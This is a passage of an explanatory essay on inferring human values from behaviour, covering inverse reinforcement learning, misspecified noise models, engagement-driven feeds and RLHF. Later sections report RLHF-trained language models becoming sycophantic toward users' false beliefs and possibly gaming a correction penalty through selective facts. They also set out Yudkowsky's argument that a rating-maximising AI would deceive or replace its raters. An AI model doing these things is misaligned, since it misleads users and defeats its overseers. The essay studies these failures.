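They then give the analyst the person's whole policy, which specifies what she would do in every situation. No real analyst could have this much evidence, and further watching would add nothing. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if together they produce it, and the analyst's task is to find the right compatible pair.

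Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. The one-line proof pairs each reward function with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. For example, suppose the woman at the lunch counter cares only about collecting stamps. If her planner is "order soup 95% of the time in the morning and 32.5% of the time at the counter, whatever you want", her orders will match the record exactly. Nobody believes in such a planner, but the reasons for rejecting it come from outside the record of her orders.

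The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. To find the probability of her choices given a reward function, an analyst has to add up over all possible planners:

P(choices | R) = sum over planners of P(choices | R, planner) × P(planner).

This sum is undefined without a prior probability for each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that facts about what is the case never imply what ought to be the case.

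Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which actions are optimal, and if a person always acts optimally, an analyst can resolve other ambiguities by watching her in enough different environments. This method fails when the analyst doesn't know how she errs.

Three compatible pairs are especially easy to build from any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

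| What she wants | How she plans | What a system serving those wants would do |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever she does (1 for her actual choice, 0 for any other) | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy her, mistakes included |
| Nothing (every action is worth 0) | She acts as she does whatever the rewards are | Anything at all |
| The opposite of whatever she does (−1 for her actual choice, 0 for any other) | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Avoid every choice she would make |

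An analyst can also take any sensible pairing of a person's preferences with a way of choosing, and reverse both. One reading of the lunch orders was that the woman wants soup throughout but lapses at the counter. The reversed reading is that she much prefers burgers and systematically picks the dish she likes less, except when she lapses. The two reversals cancel out, so both readings predict the same orders.

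### How badly a system could do

Regret is how much less reward the system's policy earns than the best possible policy would, measured by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann adopt a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) showing that if nothing restricts the true reward function, then for any policy the system follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest possible.

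Suppose a system picks the woman's lunch on 100 days, and any dish may be worth between −1 and 1 to her. If the system always brings soup, the worst case is that soup is worth −1 and a burger 1. The system then earns −100 when it could have earned 100, so its regret is 200, the maximum. If it brings soup on half the days and a burger on the other half, it earns 0 in both that case and the reverse, so its regret is 100. Any other mixture has a higher regret in one of the two cases.

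This worst-case claim means that behaviour alone can't rule out regret on this scale, not that large regret is likely.

### Why simpler explanations don't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simpler ones, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that the razor does not rule out the planner that ignores all rewards, even though that planner looks contrived.

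They measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for everything the woman would ever do is a million bits long. A short instruction that applies the planner to the reward function turns any compatible pair into a program for her behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than a million bits. Adding "ignore the rewards and do this" and a reward function that is zero everywhere to the million-bit program gives a degenerate pair. If the additions take 100 bits, this pair is 1,000,100 bits long, close to the minimum. The other two degenerate pairs need similar additions, and reversing a sensible pair needs only the two minus signs.

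Armstrong and Mindermann prove this part only for programming languages in which the conversions from one pair to another are short, which they call "reasonable" languages. They need this condition because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. They acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the code "0" and every other pair has an enormously long code.

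A pair can also be close to the minimum complexity and still be improbable. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit, so a pair that is 100 bits longer than another starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable. If the sensible pair happened to be the shortest, Occam's razor could still distinguish it from the degenerate ones. Distinguishing it from the reversed pair would be harder, since a program that looks for the smallest number needn't be longer than one that looks for the largest.

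So the case against Occam's razor also depends on the sensible pair being clearly longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture. Their main reason is that a sensible pair contains information about her errors as well as her behaviour. It implies how far she falls short of what she wants in every situation, and why anchoring affects her more when she buys chocolate than when she buys wine. The degenerate pairs lack this detail, because she never falls short in the first two and always falls short by the same amount in the third. They add that philosophers and economists have searched for a very long time for a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour, without finding one.

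A referee for the conference version, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), complained that the draft simply assumed the extra complexity. The referee found the explanation in the reply convincing, but thought the paper's real contribution was the argument about simplicity, since Everitt and his colleagues had already proved the theorem about regret.

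The argument still has a gap. Sensible pairs are surely complex, but so is human behaviour, and what matters is which takes the longer program. If the woman's behaviour comes from wants that pass through faulty reasoning, the shortest program for her behaviour may contain those wants and that reasoning as parts. The sensible pair would then add almost no length, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would have to include the sensible pair. The long search for a simple rule is weak evidence against this, since nobody has searched through programs in order of length. Physicists haven't done so either, and few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

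Two accounts of a person's wants can agree about all her behaviour and still lead to very different results when a machine acts on them. A comment under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a machine that observes someone who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. The machine could conclude that she would rather do without coffee but can't wake up without it. It could also conclude that she wants heroin and is mistaken not to try it, because anyone who tries it goes on to act as if they want more. For comparison, the essay imagines a physical theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could tell that theory from general relativity, but this does no harm because engineers would get the same answers from either one.

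### People who read each other's wants

People seem to tell each other's errors from their values every day by watching what they do, which the theorem implies is impossible. A colleague who watches the woman hesitate at the grill, order a burger and sigh can guess that she meant to have soup. If he asks her, she will often confirm this, and his guess helps him predict what she will do tomorrow.

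Armstrong answers that human minds are built alike. The colleague interprets her with roughly the same mental equipment she uses on herself, so they reach similar conclusions. His skill at prediction evolved together with that equipment, so it isn't surprising that the two work well together. His success doesn't contradict the theorem, because in addition to her behaviour he relies on strong beliefs about how people go wrong, which he would hold before seeing any of her lunches. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise conclude that if people agree in their judgements about each other's wants, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn by observation.

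They call these normative assumptions. A later essay, *Normative assumptions*, defines them as assumptions that distinguish between pairs that produce the same policy. Examples are "anchoring is a mistake" and "people mean what they say when they express regret". The colleague's guess depends on the assumption that most people's intuition about what counts as a mistake is correct. Her agreement can't confirm this, because it comes from the same intuition. His predictions can't confirm it either, because the reversed account of her wants would predict her orders just as well.

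Some people feel this makes too much of an obviously true premise. Armstrong thinks the disagreement is mostly one of emphasis, since both sides would build the same machine. He says we choose to accept the premise because it fits our intuitions, while they say our intuitions show it to be true.

### How far the shared assumptions reach

If people's intuitions about error are similar, a programmer could try to copy them into a machine. Programmers already do something like this when they build a detector for clickbait, meaning articles that people click on but wouldn't really want to read. They collect examples, train a model on them and adjust it until the results look right. Clicks don't show which articles people regret opening, so the programmers supply that information from their own judgement, though the work may feel to them like ordinary debugging.

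This is a reasonable way around the theorem, because it gives the machine the prior over planners that behaviour can't supply. But it commits the programmer to a particular group's judgement, and people's judgements differ more than the keyboard example suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles where many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The 50 people who watched the diner in the earlier experiment also divided almost evenly over whether she preferred the café. A programmer who wants to use shared intuitions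 therefore has to decide whose to use, and whether to use the ones people have before or after hearing opposing arguments.

These intuitions also come from ordinary human situations. They work for judging a colleague's choices at lunch, but there is less reason to trust them for a society transformed by powerful machines, or for people who have altered their own minds. Using them in those cases means further assuming that judgements about familiar mistakes apply to unfamiliar ones.

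### Demanding a simpler planner or a simpler reward

Another reply still uses Occam's razor, but applies it more strictly to the planner than to the reward function. Perhaps people's wants are complicated but their ways of pursuing them are fairly simple. If so, an analyst should require a simple planner and allow a complicated reward function, rather than judging the pair only by its total length.

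In the keyboard example, the rule gives the wrong account because it pairs the plain planner with the odd reward, which makes anchoring something she values. A rule that requires a simple reward function gives the right answer for the keyboard, but it would count someone's intricate tastes in music or cooking as errors. Each rule depends on a normative assumption about where human complexity lies, and neither assumption seems true in general.

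The uneven rules don't remove the degenerate pairs either, because the pair in which she wants whatever she does has an extremely simple planner, and the pair in which she wants nothing has the simplest possible reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring both halves to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs but allows a patchwork in which she wants nothing on weekdays and whatever she does at weekends. They find that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, since the planner that ignores rewards takes about as long to run as the behaviour itself. An analyst can forbid each bad pair, but others nearly as bad will take its place. By the time the analyst has forbidden them all, the prohibitions amount to a description of the sensible pair.

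A more promising proposal, in a comment under *Reward learning summary*, is to score each planner by the average reward it would earn over randomly chosen reward functions, and to base the prior on that score. The planner that always picks the worst option scores very badly, so the reversed pairs become improbable. The planner that ignores rewards also scores poorly. But this prior favours the perfectly rational planner most, and under that planner the woman wanted every burger she ordered. A penalty for odd reward functions could counter this, though someone would have to decide how to weigh oddness in what a person wants against incompetence in pursuing it. The normative assumption here is that people are generally good at getting what they want. It is plausible and rules out many pairs, but it doesn't identify the lunches at which the woman chose something she didn't want.

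### Looking inside the mind

The theorem assumes that the analyst has only the policy to work from. A system that knew how the mind works would not be limited in this way, and Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where such knowledge helps. A poker player holds a full house, and her opponent can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money, and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. The two motives are exact opposites, but either could explain the call. Someone who could read her decision procedure would see which estimate she used, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose.

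Reading a procedure this way depends on knowing what its parts mean. The example is easy because one line of the procedure is labelled "probability of winning". Neurons have no labels, so deciding which pattern of activity stands for a belief, a wish or a calculation itself requires interpretation.

Sometimes even a complete and labelled procedure isn't enough to show what an agent wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent with two buttons. Its entire program is to press the first button repeatedly until an outsider presses a switch, then press the second until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch resembles brain surgery against its will. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch may change what it enjoys. The program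 is the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from reading it which is true.

Brains are more complicated than this agent, but some researchers think they contain something close to a reward function. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes one part of the brain that learns from experience and another, mostly hardwired, that sets the goals and reward signals for that learning. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* makes a similar claim and says neuroscience has given the second part too little attention. If these researchers are right, an analyst could look for the woman's reward function in her brain instead of inferring it from her lunches.

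In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin considers whether a machine should adopt the human reward function as its target. The brain's innate rewards include food, sex and some kinds of social contact, but not books or particular friendships, which people have to learn to value. A life full of innate reward might still be good in many ways, especially if making progress in learning is also rewarding, as some psychologists believe. But on some theories, direct stimulation of the brain would also be highly rewarding, and most philosophers doubt that a life of stimulation would be good. Butlin also notes that people seem to have several systems for learning what is valuable, so there may be no single reward function to find.

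Evidence from the brain would add information to the record of her orders. A scan might show that the smell of the grill sets off a strong reward signal before she has thought about soup. That would help explain why she orders the burger, but an analyst could still read the signal as either the cause of a lapse or a sign of what she enjoys. Treating the brain's reward signals as her values is a normative assumption, and probably a worse one than trusting her colleague's intuition. What she says about her lunches is also evidence, but speech is behaviour too, so using it requires an assumption about when people are right about themselves.

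### If there is no reward function to find

All these replies depend on the assumption that a person consists of a reward function and a planner. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects that assumption. It disputes that people roughly maximise expected utility, that a reward function can represent their preferences, and that preferences are an adequate stand-in for values. People have limited resources for thinking, hold values that they can't measure on a common scale, and often construct their preferences when asked.

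If this is right, the shortest program for the woman's behaviour probably doesn't divide into wants and reasoning. It would have many interacting parts, none of which could be identified as her reward function. This undermines the hope that Occam's razor could find the sensible pair, because that hope relied on the pair being a real part of what produces her behaviour. It also changes the role of normative assumptions. *Reward learning summary* describes sorting out a person's values as closer to defining them than to discovering them. *Normative assumptions* holds that such assumptions are neither correct nor incorrect in themselves, so the test is whether they give a good definition of what people want.

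Suppose a machine buys keyboards for a woman whose offers are influenced by the number 90. The machine needs a price, so its builder has to decide whether that influence should affect what she pays. The builder can defend the decision with reasons that other people accept, but not with more data on her offers.

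## What follows when systematic errors are modelled as noise

Builders often model systematic errors as noise without noticing. They adopt the Boltzmann model, which treats every departure from the best choice as random, and trust that enough data will average these departures out. Random errors do cancel as data accumulate, because they point in all directions, but systematic errors point in one direction and end up in the inferred reward.

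### Errors that more data can't remove

Suppose someone mentions the number 90 before each of the woman's offers for the keyboard. Every offer is then $41.25 plus a random error with a standard deviation of $5. Averaging 100 offers typically reduces the random error to about 50 cents, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to about 5 cents. But averaging doesn't reduce the $16.25 that she adds because of the number. If anchoring is a mistake, an analyst who models her offers as value plus noise becomes more certain with each offer of a price that is far too high.

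With choices, the result can be worse, because an error can reverse the order of the options. Imagine a woman who wants to swim before work. She sets her alarm for six, but on 8 mornings out of 10 she switches it off half asleep and misses the pool. With β at 1, the Boltzmann model gives swimming a lead over staying in bed of

ln(20/80) = −1.39.

| Mornings observed | Swims | Inferred lead of swimming | Approximate 95% range |
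|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | −1.39 | −2.94 to 0.16 |
| 100 | 20 | −1.39 | −1.88 to −0.90 |
| 1,000 | 200 | −1.39 | −1.54 to −1.23 |

After ten mornings, the analyst can't quite rule out that she prefers swimming. After a thousand, the analyst is sure that she doesn't.

Lowering β doesn't help, because that only stretches the scale of the inferred rewards, and swimming still gets the lower one. In all the usual noise models, a person choosing between two options picks the better one at least half the time, so none of these models can describe someone who usually fails to do what she wants.

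If a woman sets an alarm to go swimming on 100 mornings but swims on only 20, a model with lapses can explain her record as well as the noise model does while implying that she strongly prefers swimming. On 80 mornings she switches off the alarm before considering anything, and on the other 20 she is awake enough to choose and always swims. The noise model rules out this explanation by assumption. An assistant that relies on it might cancel her pool membership, when she would rather have an alarm clock on the far side of the room.

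If she missed the pool only 3 times in 10, the inferred lead would be 0.85. The analyst would then get the order right but underestimate how much she likes swimming.

### Mistakes about what a person knows or plans

Steinhardt and Evans describe similar failures that start with a wrong assumption about what someone knows. As with the closed noodle shop, an analyst who assumes that a person knew a café had shut will infer that she went there for the walk. If a man keeps forgetting his passwords and the analyst assumes he remembers them, the analyst will infer that he enjoys resetting them.

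Steinhardt and Evans's main example is a person who has nine days to write a tedious paper and writes it on the last one. If she were rational, she would gain nothing by waiting, because the work is equally tedious every day and an early paper is slightly better. Under a model of rational choice plus noise, each day of waiting is therefore evidence that she doesn't care about the paper. In their simulation, after six days this model assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally wrote it, the model attributed all her behaviour to a high level of noise, and its estimate returned to roughly what it had been before the first day. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

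A calculation with invented numbers shows how she can care and still wait. Writing costs her 1 on the day she does it, the finished paper is worth 2.5 a day later, and she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Each morning she compares

writing today: −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25

writing tomorrow: −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33.

Each day before the deadline, writing the paper tomorrow looks better to her than writing it today. On the last day the choice is between 0.25 and nothing, so she writes it.

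Long plans cause a further problem. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model that includes her goal could predict all of them, but a small flaw elsewhere in the model could bring it below 99%. A programmer who selects for accuracy would then choose the model with the wrong values.

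Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to object that a model with the right goal should also predict details, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam. But they are wary of this objection because language researchers once had a similar hope. Models that predicted each word from the few words before it did better than models built on grammar, although sentences do have a grammatical structure. The data may also leave out the goal. An internet company can record a student's evenings with her course notes, but probably not the exam or the job she gets afterwards.

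### Which errors the Boltzmann model can absorb safely

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) assume unlimited data and study how a person can deviate from the Boltzmann model before an analyst who relies on it goes wrong. They draw a line between deviations that mislead the analyst and those that don't, for any number of options. The swimmer who fails 3 times in 10 and the one who fails 8 times in 10 fall on different sides of it.

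An analyst may only need a reward function that ranks the right policies highest. The Boltzmann model guarantees this if and only if, in every situation, the person's most likely action is the one that is best for her. She can err often and systematically, as long as no single mistake is more common than the right choice.

The guarantee covers only the top of the ranking. Suppose a diner likes soup best, then burgers, then salad, but is embarrassed to order burgers in front of colleagues. She orders soup 50% of the time, salad 30% and a burger 20%. An assistant using the Boltzmann model will correctly bring her soup. When the soup runs out, it will bring salad, though she would rather have a burger. Skalse and Abate prove that if the analyst needs the whole ordering of policies to be right, the model can be wrong only about the value of β.

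A model in which people always choose the best option does worse because it tolerates no deviation, even for the top of the ranking. Both models also fail if the analyst is wrong about the discount rate or about what the person's actions lead to. Skalse and Abate were surprised by the discounting result because researchers usually pick the rate somewhat arbitrarily. But they required the answer to be exactly right, and they presume that a nearly correct rate would give a nearly correct result.

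### How much damage a small error can do

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much errors in the model of a person affect the reward inferred from her choices. It measures the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of an action's probability under the person's real policy minus the logarithm of its probability under the model, averaged over the actions she takes. A divergence of zero means the model is exactly right.

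In the worst case, the inferred reward function can be badly wrong even when the model of the person is almost right. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, and any model, there could be a real person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose reward function differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible. This holds even if every observed action was the one she was most likely to take.

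An example adapted from theirs shows how this can happen. Someone sets a dimmer switch anywhere between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), and the analyst sees her choose 0.7. Under the Boltzmann model, she probably likes bright rooms. But suppose that people who love the dark behave just as the model predicts, except that they are a billion times more likely to choose a setting within a tiny interval around 0.7. If the interval is a trillionth of the scale wide, this exception affects only about one choice in a thousand, so the model is almost right about them. But it is wrong about the one choice the analyst saw, which is overwhelming evidence that she loves the dark.

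Nobody has habits like this, and Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice. They therefore look for a condition that excludes them, and settle on strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that as an option's reward rises, a person who has come to prefer that option never switches back. If she already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better won't make her choose vanilla. With this condition, and if only one reward function fits the data best, the damage has a limit:

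expected squared error in reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the divergence halves the limit, so work on better models of people pays off.

They tested this in simple grid worlds and in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Ten people played, and they often crashed because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The researchers built a model of the players' pooled behaviour. They then inferred the pad's position using a series of player models, ranging from a nearly perfect player to the one based on the real players. The closer the model was to the real players, the smaller the error in the inferred position, and no small error in the model led to a very large error in the inference.

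This is encouraging for anyone improving a decent model, but it offers little reassurance about the swimmer. If swimming is worth 3 more to her than staying in bed, the Boltzmann model with β at 1 predicts that she will swim on 95% of mornings, but she swims on 20%. The divergence is about 2, so a limit proportional to it allows a large error. The experiments also posed an easier problem than inferring values, because the unknown reward was a single number.

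Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also object to the measure of error. If soup is worth 0.01 more than a burger and the analyst infers 0.01 less, the numerical error is small, but a system that acts on the inference always brings the wrong dish. Inferring a difference of 100 instead of 1 is a much larger numerical error, yet the system still brings the right dish. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. By this measure, they conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They also point out that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and that nobody has shown how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

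So the theory doesn't settle how much harm to expect in practice. That depends on which errors people make and how hard a system pursues the values it infers.

### When a platform takes clicks for wishes

Social media companies have more records of behaviour than anyone else, and those records show some of the clearest systematic errors in people's choices. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model such a company in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, the company wants to make its users happy but sees only how long they stay. The users have inconsistent preferences, so they sometimes decide what is worth their while and sometimes carry on mindlessly.

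Here is a much simplified version with invented numbers. Reading a post takes time that a user values at 1. The first post of a visit is worth 3 to her, and the rest, which resemble it, are worth nothing. If she were in full control, she would read one post and leave with a net gain of 2. But after each post, she impulsively reads the next one with probability p.

| Probability p of carrying on | Average posts per visit | Net gain to the user |
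|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | −1 |

A company that takes longer visits as a sign of greater enjoyment will keep making its posts harder to leave. Engagement rises while the user gets less and less out of each visit. At p = 0.75, any visit would leave her worse off, so she stops opening the app if she makes that choice in a calm moment. Kleinberg and his colleagues find both effects in their own model, where long sessions can give users little and engagement can rise steadily until users suddenly quit. They also find changes that both raise engagement and make users happier, as better first posts would do here. The company can't tell from engagement alone which kind of change it has made.

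An audit of Twitter supports the concern in the case of political tweets. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking with those in a reverse-chronological feed, and asked users about both. The ranking showed more emotionally charged tweets and more tweets hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users didn't prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose.

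A defender of the ranking could reply that people click on what they really like and tell researchers what sounds respectable. The audit can't rule this out because it relies on what users say. When Milli and colleagues explored a ranking based on stated preferences, it reduced angry and hostile content, but it may also have shown users more of what they already agreed with.

### Raters who reward agreement

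Language models trained with RLHF often become more sycophantic, meaning that they agree with users who are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace this from the raters to the finished model. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of every answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(pressure × reward),

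where the pressure is how strongly training pursues reward. Suppose that before training a model agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers, and that raters' preferences give agreeing answers a reward of 1 and corrections a reward of 0. With a pressure of 1, the share of agreeing answers rises to 54%. With a pressure of 2 it rises to 76%, and with 4 to 96%. The raters' bias is the same in each case, and harder training makes the result worse. A model that agreed only 1% of the time to begin with would reach just 2.7% at a pressure of 1.

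The reward itself depends on how raters compare agreeing answers with corrections. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley-Terry model fits the comparisons, agreement gets the higher average reward exactly when the log odds of preferring it, averaged over all such pairs, are positive. This is stricter than winning most comparisons. Suppose agreement beats nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth correction is so good that agreement beats it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log odds are

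0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) = −0.09,

so corrections get the higher average reward. Rare but excellent corrections can therefore outweigh a mild bias, at least while the pressure is low.

To see how common the bias is, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistake, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They generated 64 answers that endorsed each mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average than the corrections.

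They then tested whether this predicts behaviour. A language model wrote several answers to each question, and they kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made agreement with the mistake more frequent on questions where agreement earned the higher average reward, and rarer on the others. On most questions, the truth earned the higher average reward.

The experiment doesn't show directly that raters caused the bias, since the researchers examined finished reward models and not the raters' original choices. They suggest that raters may like answers that feel supportive, or may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that if shared misconceptions matter much, people who rate answers to their own questions should produce more sycophantic models than independent raters do.

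### Why a better fit can make matters worse

In *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best explanation of their ratings also predicts the errors. A system that learns to predict ratings perfectly has therefore learned what people approve of, mistakes included, rather than what they want. He expects a sufficiently powerful system that maximised those ratings to kill the raters, because deceiving or replacing them would earn higher ratings than serving them.

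*What Values May an AI Learn?* describes a chatbot that learns to predict how people will rate its answers. It could learn to value saying what is true or saying what the user believes, and the two are about equally simple to learn. If a user is mistaken about 10 questions in 100 and rewards whatever she believes, valuing truth predicts her reward 90 times, while valuing agreement with her predicts it all 100 times. Further training therefore favours agreement, and more accurate data on her ratings makes it favour agreement more strongly.

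The first part of the argument is hard to dispute, as the keyboard example showed. The sycophancy results show that something similar happens in practice, though not on most questions. The conclusion that this leads to catastrophe needs further premises about how powerful the system is and how single-mindedly it pursues ratings. *What Values May an AI Learn?* acknowledges that its imagined chatbot differs from present language models, which start from human text and probably behave decently in large part because of that.

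But errors that are regular enough for a system to learn are also regular enough for a developer to model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes an attempt to do this by giving every comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a known bias. The comparison then gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

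where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and a choice with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. The judge assesses the answer that the rater chose, and not just the question, so a rater who avoids a common trap keeps her full influence.

The test used questions about 29 biases, such as anchoring. Each question had one unbiased answer and one biased one, and simulated raters preferred the biased answer at a set rate. Before this training, the language model chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time.

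| Biased labels per unbiased label | After training with fixed β | After training with varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for every unbiased one, a quarter of the labels were right, but the model trained with a fixed β was right less than 2% of the time. Training had led it to give the higher-reward answer almost every time. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, for the same reason that a lower β didn't help with the swimmer. Varying β works because it can change which answer gets the higher reward. At three to one, the unbiased answer gets the higher reward if its label has more than three times the β of each biased label. At five to one, its label needs more than five times the β, which helps explain why the gain shrinks.

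### What correcting the errors requires

These gains depended on the judge recognising the errors. On the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, varying β raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. On the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias, partly because the judge was systematically wrong about some biases and they had to reverse its scores.

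They could check the judge because their questions had known right answers. Nobody knows the right answer for the swimmer's mornings, or for a rater who prefers a comforting reply to an accurate one and might still want the comfort on reflection. The paper acknowledges that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but defends the practice because psychologists have long documented these particular biases. That defence is much stronger for textbook fallacies than for disputed wishes.

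Shapira and colleagues propose a correction for sycophancy that has similar requirements. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief, just large enough to keep agreement from becoming more common than before training. In the example where agreement received a reward of 1 and correction 0, the penalty is 1, which brings the share of agreeing answers back to 30%. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested it. It requires a program that can distinguish agreement from neutrality and identify which beliefs are false. They warn that any such program will make mistakes, and that the model may learn to exploit them during training. For example, it could learn to endorse a user's error by choosing which facts to mention.

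A developer can also try to help raters make fewer errors. In scalable oversight, AI systems help people judge answers that are hard to check, for example by pointing out a flaw in a proof. *What Values May an AI Learn?* describes this as useful but probably not enough, since a more capable system could still learn what persuades its raters. The assisting AI must also not share the raters' errors, which is a real risk if developers trained it on similar ratings.

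Correcting the errors once is not enough. As training goes on, the model gives answers that the raters have never seen, and they may misjudge those in new ways. A developer therefore has to keep checking ratings of the model's latest answers. Independent experts can do this for facts or proofs, but when the answers concern what someone wants, the developer has to go back and ask that person.

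## What people say when shown their own inconsistencies

The simplest way to ask is to show the person her conflicting choices and let her say which ones she stands by. The woman who bought 100 lunches could look at her record, see the 27 burgers, and say she had meant to order soup each time. That answer would favour the reading in which she lapses at the counter.

An analyst who relies on a person's explanation of her inconsistent choices assumes that a choice was an error if she withdraws it once she understands the conflict. This assumption is normative but modest, because the analyst judges her by her own standards. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, discuss a definition by the economist Itzhak Gilboa that rests on the same idea. Under this definition, behaviour is rational for someone if she doesn't wish to change it after hearing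 an analysis of it. The analyst's assumption can still fail. The person may withdraw a choice that suited her because the questioner seems to expect it, or keep a mistaken one because she is tired of answering.

### Savage changes his mind

The best-known withdrawal of this kind began over lunch in Paris in May 1952. The French economist Maurice Allais asked the American statistician Leonard Savage to choose between gambles 1 and 2 below, and then between gambles 3 and 4. Each gamble is equivalent to drawing one of 100 tickets:

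| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Savage chose gamble 1, which pays for certain, and gamble 4, which offers a much larger prize than gamble 3 at nearly the same odds. This pattern is the Allais paradox. It broke Savage's own theory, in which a person gives each prize a utility and takes the gamble with the highest average. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $2,500,000 a utility of 1 and $500,000 a utility of u. Then his choices require

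gamble 1 over gamble 2: u > 0.89u + 0.10, so 0.11u > 0.10

gamble 4 over gamble 3: 0.10 > 0.11u.

No value of u satisfies both.

Savage later reconsidered the gambles using the tickets. Within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so he set them aside. On the other 11 tickets, both pairs offer the same choice between a certain $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain money, switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

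Dietrich and colleagues can't find an error, in the ordinary sense, in Savage's answers over lunch. He knew every prize and probability, reasoned correctly and didn't give in to temptation. He later looked at the gambles differently. Given only the odds, he compared a 10% chance of winning with an 11% chance, and the difference seemed trivial. With the tickets, he compared certainty with a small risk of getting nothing. He trusted the second view more, which is understandable because his theory describes choices in that form. But he admitted that his first answers still attracted him, and someone without a theory to defend might trust the first view.

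Savage's other example has the same gap. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85, which seems little next to the price of the car. Then he reflects that he wouldn't pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. Savage concludes that the temptation was the error, but doesn't explain why the man shouldn't instead decide he had been too stingy about radios.

### People who keep their choices

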